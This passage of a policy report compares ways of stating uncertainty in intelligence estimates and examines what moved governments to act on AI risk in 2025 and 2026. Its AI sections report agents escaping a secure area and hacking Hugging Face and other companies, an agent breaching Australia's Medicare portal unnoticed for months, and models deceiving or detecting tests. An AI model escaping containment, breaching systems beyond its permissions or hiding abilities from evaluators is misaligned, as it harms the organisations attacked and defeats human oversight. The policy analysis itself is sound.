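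The inquiries' terms of reference also shaped their findings. The Agranat Commission recommended removing senior officers but did not judge ministers' responsibility to parliament. The Senate committee left officials' use of the Iraq intelligence for a later report, and the Silberman-Robb Commission had no authority to examine it. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, a study of the 1973 war, observes that governments often make scapegoats of their intelligence services after a surprise. These reviews are therefore better evidence about analysts' mistakes than about how often officials ignored good advice.

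### What each format could have prevented

A fixed scale of probability words could have helped most in 1961, with the phrase "fair chance". In 2002 it might have led the drafters to ask whether "Iraq has chemical weapons" meant "almost certainly" or only "likely". It would not have helped in 1973, because analysts would have picked the lowest term on the scale.

Numbers would have shown more clearly than probability words how far the agencies disagreed about Iraq's weapons, and would have let them track how their estimate changed as inspectors searched. But an estimate of "95%" based on false claims from the informant Curveball would have been as wrong as "high confidence" was.

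A causal model would have been most useful for the Bay of Pigs, where Kennedy kept changing the steps, and for Yugoslavia, where one wrong forecast led to another. For Iraq, it could have shown how much of the biological weapons case came from one man. But a causal model is not enough by itself. Israeli analysts had one in 1973, the conception, and they used it to dismiss whatever did not fit. Setting out a rival model beside it would have been the best protection.

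Anthropic's "low" rating for misalignment risk is open to the same danger, because it relies on the assumption that the company's models lack strong covert capabilities. That assumption may be sound, as the conception once was, but assessors need a test of those capabilities that does not depend on the assumption, and someone assigned to argue that the models already have them.

Analysts in 1990 could have given officials a date to reassess Yugoslavia, although none of the three formats would have given them more time for the country or more interest in it. A warning such as "If there is no revolt in Kosovo by March, war between the republics becomes more likely than not" would have been easier to act on during another crisis than a forecast of collapse within two years, because officials could have scheduled a review for March.

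## What moved governments to act on AI

Nobody ran an experiment to test what led to governments' AI decisions in 2025 and 2026, and ministers rarely explain which document changed their minds. The best clues are when a government acted and whether its decision matches the warning it had just received. By these measures, incidents and demonstrations seem to have had more effect than written assessments, though most of the decisions that followed were voluntary or unfinished.

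### A scientific report without a request

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave governments the second International AI Safety Report. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* describes it as material for diplomatic talks around a summit in India.

The executive summary, probably the only part most ministers read, expresses uncertainty almost entirely in words. It describes three paths for AI progress up to 2030 as "plausible": slowing down, continuing at the current rate or accelerating dramatically. These cover every possibility, and the summary gives no odds for any of them. Most of its numbers describe things already measured, such as the 77% of vulnerabilities in real software that an AI agent found during a competition.

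Disagreement among experts partly explains the wording. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of losing control of AI. People who disagree about the odds can all accept "plausible", just as Kent's colleagues all accepted "a serious possibility".

Bengio and colleagues were more useful where they said what would have to happen for a risk to arise. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for "loss of control", in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. For that to become possible, they wrote, systems would have to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down.

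That July, OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) says the agent was reportedly loose for a week before OpenAI realised. Hugging Face contained the attack, so this was not a full loss of control. Still, an official who knew the conditions could have recognised that an AI system had partly met the first.

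There is no clear example of a government decision that cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.). An Australian government summary of the report, updated in June, repeats the possible paths for AI progress and concludes that developers, researchers and policymakers need to adopt appropriate risk management practices. Most officials would have agreed with that conclusion before reading the report.

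Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the first edition at the Munich Security Conference in 2025 and said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, points to both the report and Kyle's speech as authorities that campaigners can cite to other politicians. Scientific reports may therefore influence decisions mostly through people who quote them, and that influence would be hard to trace.

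### A scenario the vice president read

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story set in the near future. An imaginary American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research while racing a Chinese rival, and one of its models turns out to be pursuing its own aims. In one ending the race continues, and in the other people slow it down. Because claims about the future are often vague, Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible". The story is a causal model in narrative form, with steps and dates but no overall probability.

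The US vice president, JD Vance, said of *AI 2027*, "I actually read the paper", in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, an online debate between the critic SE Gyges and several readers, quotes the interview. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and end up dominating the United States with its AI.

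Gyges thinks this answer shows that the story failed completely. So much of its plot concerns the race with China that a reader could easily conclude that the race is what matters, even though the writers said they were not recommending anything. Another participant replied that Washington usually wants to beat China at any new technology, so it was a great success that Vance did not dismiss a pause. The interview can't settle the argument, because nobody knows what Vance would have said before reading the story. It also records an opinion rather than a decision, and the administration did not seriously reconsider safety testing until the following spring, after a different event.

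The date in the title also caused trouble. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, 2030 10%, and all later years together 43%. The most likely year is 2027, but AGI has an 80% chance of arriving after that, and the median is 2030, the year the running total first passes 50%.

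A reader who remembers only "2027" will treat any delay as a failed prediction. Marcus, who had criticised the scenario from the start, reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, was angry when one of its creators postponed the date. But Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that by November 2026 experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. An official who had relaxed when the date slipped would have had to change course again. A list of probabilities by year would have made both revisions look less dramatic.

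*AI 2040*, the team's next scenario (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), they would do this by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Even a vice president who agreed with the whole plan would need China's cooperation to carry it out.

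### 140 briefings and one statement

ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, but it asked British politicians only to sign a statement, which is much easier. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez spoke to parliamentarians in 126 of them and only to their staff in the other 14. About 42% of the briefings were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. By February 2026, more than 100 parliamentarians had signed the statement.

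The statement's signatories agree that Nobel prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies consider reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The statement gives no probability, in words or numbers, and does not explain how AI would cause extinction.

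In the briefings, García Martínez first shows politicians the names of the experts and company heads who signed a 2023 warning, and then explains why those people are worried. García Martínez doesn't open with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because a campaigner would then have to prove it. This approach gets attention, but the names alone don't show how large the risk is, since someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed. Some politicians also suspect company heads of exaggerating to attract investors. García Martínez answers that scientists without such an interest give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars to speak out.

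The explanations have to be simple. In García Martínez's earlier account, 80% to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. The briefings therefore use phrases that politicians can repeat to constituents, such as "AI is grown, not built", which means that developers train a system on data rather than write its behaviour line by line.

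Advisers can also learn from these conversations where a listener disagrees. One parliamentarian said that if a company was developing something too dangerous, its board would stop it. That is an objection to one step of a causal model, and an adviser can answer it with evidence about boards. Someone who only called the risk "remote" would have been much harder to answer.

Another parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. A backbencher can at least give a signature the same day. American officials had similarly complained that the 1990 estimate on Yugoslavia offered them no course of action.

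Staff had predicted that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three of the politicians García Martínez had met had signed one. A later evaluation by lgonza and a co-author puts the share at about 48.5% among politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting. The evaluation is not independent, because the evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, and ControlAI could comment on the draft. The evaluators do disclose these links and publish their figures.

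A comparison of ControlAI with eight other British campaigns concludes that it is among the fastest. The table shows the results for four campaigns, with a monthly rate calculated from the comparison's figures.

| Campaign | Signatories | Duration | Signatories per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 7.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7.3 |
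| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | about 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 signatures from MPs | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI's record looks less exceptional if only members of the House of Commons (MPs) are counted. About half of its 93 signatories at Westminster were MPs, or roughly three a month. The People's Pledge recruited MPs more than twice as fast, although it had a sympathetic press and wide public support from the start. ControlAI began with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts in Parliament, so its record is still impressive for a staff of about three.

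This evidence does not show that the briefings caused the signatures, because there was no comparison group. Politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the invitation. Later signatories could also see that colleagues had signed, and García Martínez acknowledges that sexualised deepfakes and rapid AI progress made the issue more pressing. The evaluators attribute five to ten signatures to emails from constituents.

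ControlAI could test its briefings by making a random half of the politicians who accept an invitation wait three months. It would then ask both groups to sign before briefing those who had waited. If 45% of the briefed group and 15% of the others signed, the briefings would have raised the signing rate by 30 percentage points. A second trial could leave out the experts' names for some politicians to measure how much the names matter.

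The effect on government policy is harder to find. The House of Lords has held two debates on superintelligence, and in March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by May. ControlAI has mostly briefed people who don't run departments. The evaluators found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

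Signatures from politicians can still lead to laws. The Big Ask asked MPs only to add their names to a parliamentary motion, and Britain passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began. Later in 2026, a new British prime minister appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. One of ControlAI's leading supporters welcomed the appointment, but ControlAI's campaign may have had little to do with it, because it came with a change of leadership and around the time of the attack on Hugging Face.

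### A model too dangerous to release

The American government changed direction after a demonstration of what a new model could do. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing on the first day of his second term. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House came to see the model as a national security risk. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120, and began considering an order that would require new models to meet safety standards.

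The National Security Agency was already using Mythos, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI*, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's description. This may help explain why the demonstration had more effect than forecasts of the same danger. The British NCSC had warned about AI and hacking since 2024, but readers of its assessments had to trust its judgement about what attackers would be able to do.

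Besides Mythos, The Decoder credits the change to growing public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks as the White House's AI czar. Sacks was still advising Trump that September, so his departure may have mattered less than it seemed at the time. One source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said that officials had been working on a framework for testing AI before Mythos appeared, so the model probably accelerated plans that some officials already had.

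The government's eventual action was modest. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) describes divisions in the administration over how to handle such models. The White House abandoned one planned signing before Trump issued the order on 2 June. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) explains that the order created a voluntary programme that gives the government access to the most capable models 30 days early. Officials can then use them to search federal systems and critical infrastructure for weaknesses.

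These terms closely fit the demonstration that Mythos could find flaws, because they let the government find them first. Bargaining seems to have determined how strict the order was. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the administration had softened an earlier draft, and takes this as a sign of technology executives' influence. If so, a more precise probability of attack would probably not have produced a stricter order.

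### The White House accord

During the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

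The pact's wording supports this explanation. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which is almost exactly what the agents had done. The companies also agreed to work with independent auditors.

Politics probably explains more about the timing and the lack of legal force. Congressional elections were five weeks away, and many communities opposed the data centres that Trump wanted to build. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The incidents may have caused some of this worry, so it is only partly a rival explanation. The industry also had allies in government. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million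 in 2025 to a political committee that supports Trump.

Deadlines were later added to the accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

On the day of the accord, according to Basu, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is weaker evidence than it appears that people act on incidents and ignore warnings, because journalists have little reason to report concerns that came to nothing. The inquiries into failed intelligence estimates have the same weakness.

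### The Medicare breach

Australia is an example of how easily an incident can get credit for a policy that was already under way. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of the breach until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

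Albanese announced plans for AI guardrails in July, two months before anyone told the government about the Medicare breach. GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced* (2026) lists the priorities that followed a week later, including a legal duty of care for digital services. Contrary to what the headline suggests, the breach can't have caused these priorities, though it may have made the government more determined to act on them.

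Some of the July plans were older still. Fraser, a legal scholar, points out that the government had been promising privacy reform since 2024, and that in 2023 an official inquiry had recommended rules for automated government decisions. The priority given to consumer risks in July is more surprising, because the Treasury had concluded in October 2025 that existing consumer law was basically fit to deal with AI.

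Evidence about how models behave may have helped change the Australian government's attitude to AI risk. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". Charlton also described the work of Australia's new AI Safety Institute, which will let the government test models itself.

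If the prime minister was right that the direct effects were minor, an assessor who multiplied probability by harm would have given the breach a low score. The breach was serious because an AI agent had got into a government system and nobody told the government for about three months. Both facts suggest that a worse breach could happen and stay hidden. An assessor can include that information in a causal model, but not in a single figure for the harm the incident caused.

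### Weaknesses in encryption

Governments can also act quickly on a finding before anyone has used it to do harm. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses that their AI had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The companies have not published the details. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (The Record, December 2026) reports that US officials responded by urging organisations to switch to newer methods faster.

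The same officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but they could still have expected an immediate threat to a few systems or a widespread one in two years. A bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this year or next would need to know which of these the officials had in mind.

The National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, and wanted any continuing work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

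The agency may also have made its request to serve its own interests. It breaks other countries' codes as well as protecting American ones, so it has reasons to control such findings whatever the risk to the public. The call to switch methods also built on existing policy. American agencies had already approved replacements meant to resist quantum computers, so officials could ask people to follow the existing plan sooner.

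The case shows that a technical finding can be enough to move a government to act. Specialists can check a mathematical attack step by step, which they can't do with a forecast of extinction. Nobody outside has seen what the companies told the government, so the case doesn't show whether words, numbers or a causal account worked best.

### When waiting for an incident is too late

Incidents and demonstrations have a better record than written assessments in these cases, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because journalists tend to connect a decision to the most recent dramatic event rather than to a report that an official read a year earlier. Written plans also affected what governments did once they were alarmed. American officials had begun a testing framework before Mythos, Australia had its July priorities before it heard about Medicare, and replacements for weak encryption already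 existed.

Harm does not seem to be necessary for governments to act on AI. They responded quickly to Mythos and to the cryptographic findings because officials could check the evidence with their own specialists and had something practical to do about it. Assessors of other AI risks can try to provide evidence that officials can check and practical steps they can take.

A government also can't tell from an incident alone how strongly to react. If the finance minister learned that every criminal group now had capable AI, the news would sound equally alarming under either model, but the risk would rise far more if Model B was right. Without a causal model, the minister could easily overreact or do too little.

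Waiting for an incident is most dangerous when the first one may be the disaster. In the original payment-system example, intruders who got into the system had a 25% chance of stopping payments for more than a day. A minister who waits for the first break-in before improving the backup accepts that risk. Acting after the first break-in at a supplier would halve the risk, if there were time to finish the work, because only half of those intruders would reach the payment system. Nobody knows how many warnings, if any, would come before human extinction.

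A government can sometimes produce a warning through a test. If the payment operator hires a team to attack a copy of its system with the best available AI, and the attack succeeds, the minister gets much of the evidence a real attack would provide, without interrupting anyone's wages. The minister could also agree beforehand to fund a new backup if the attack succeeds, so that the result leads to action even if ministers are busy at the time.

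Breaking into a system during such a test is weak evidence of whether criminals would choose to attack it or how long recovery would take. A failed attempt may not be reassuring either. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Tests can't demonstrate human extinction, and they are a poor way to show slow harms, such as people gradually losing the ability to make decisions without AI. For those risks, the government has to rely on a causal model and watch for evidence that its early steps are happening.

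A government also has to hear about that evidence in time. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that its agent had escaped, and Australia did not hear about the Medicare breach for about three months. A minister who plans to act at the first sign of trouble needs companies to report such incidents within days, including those that did little damage.
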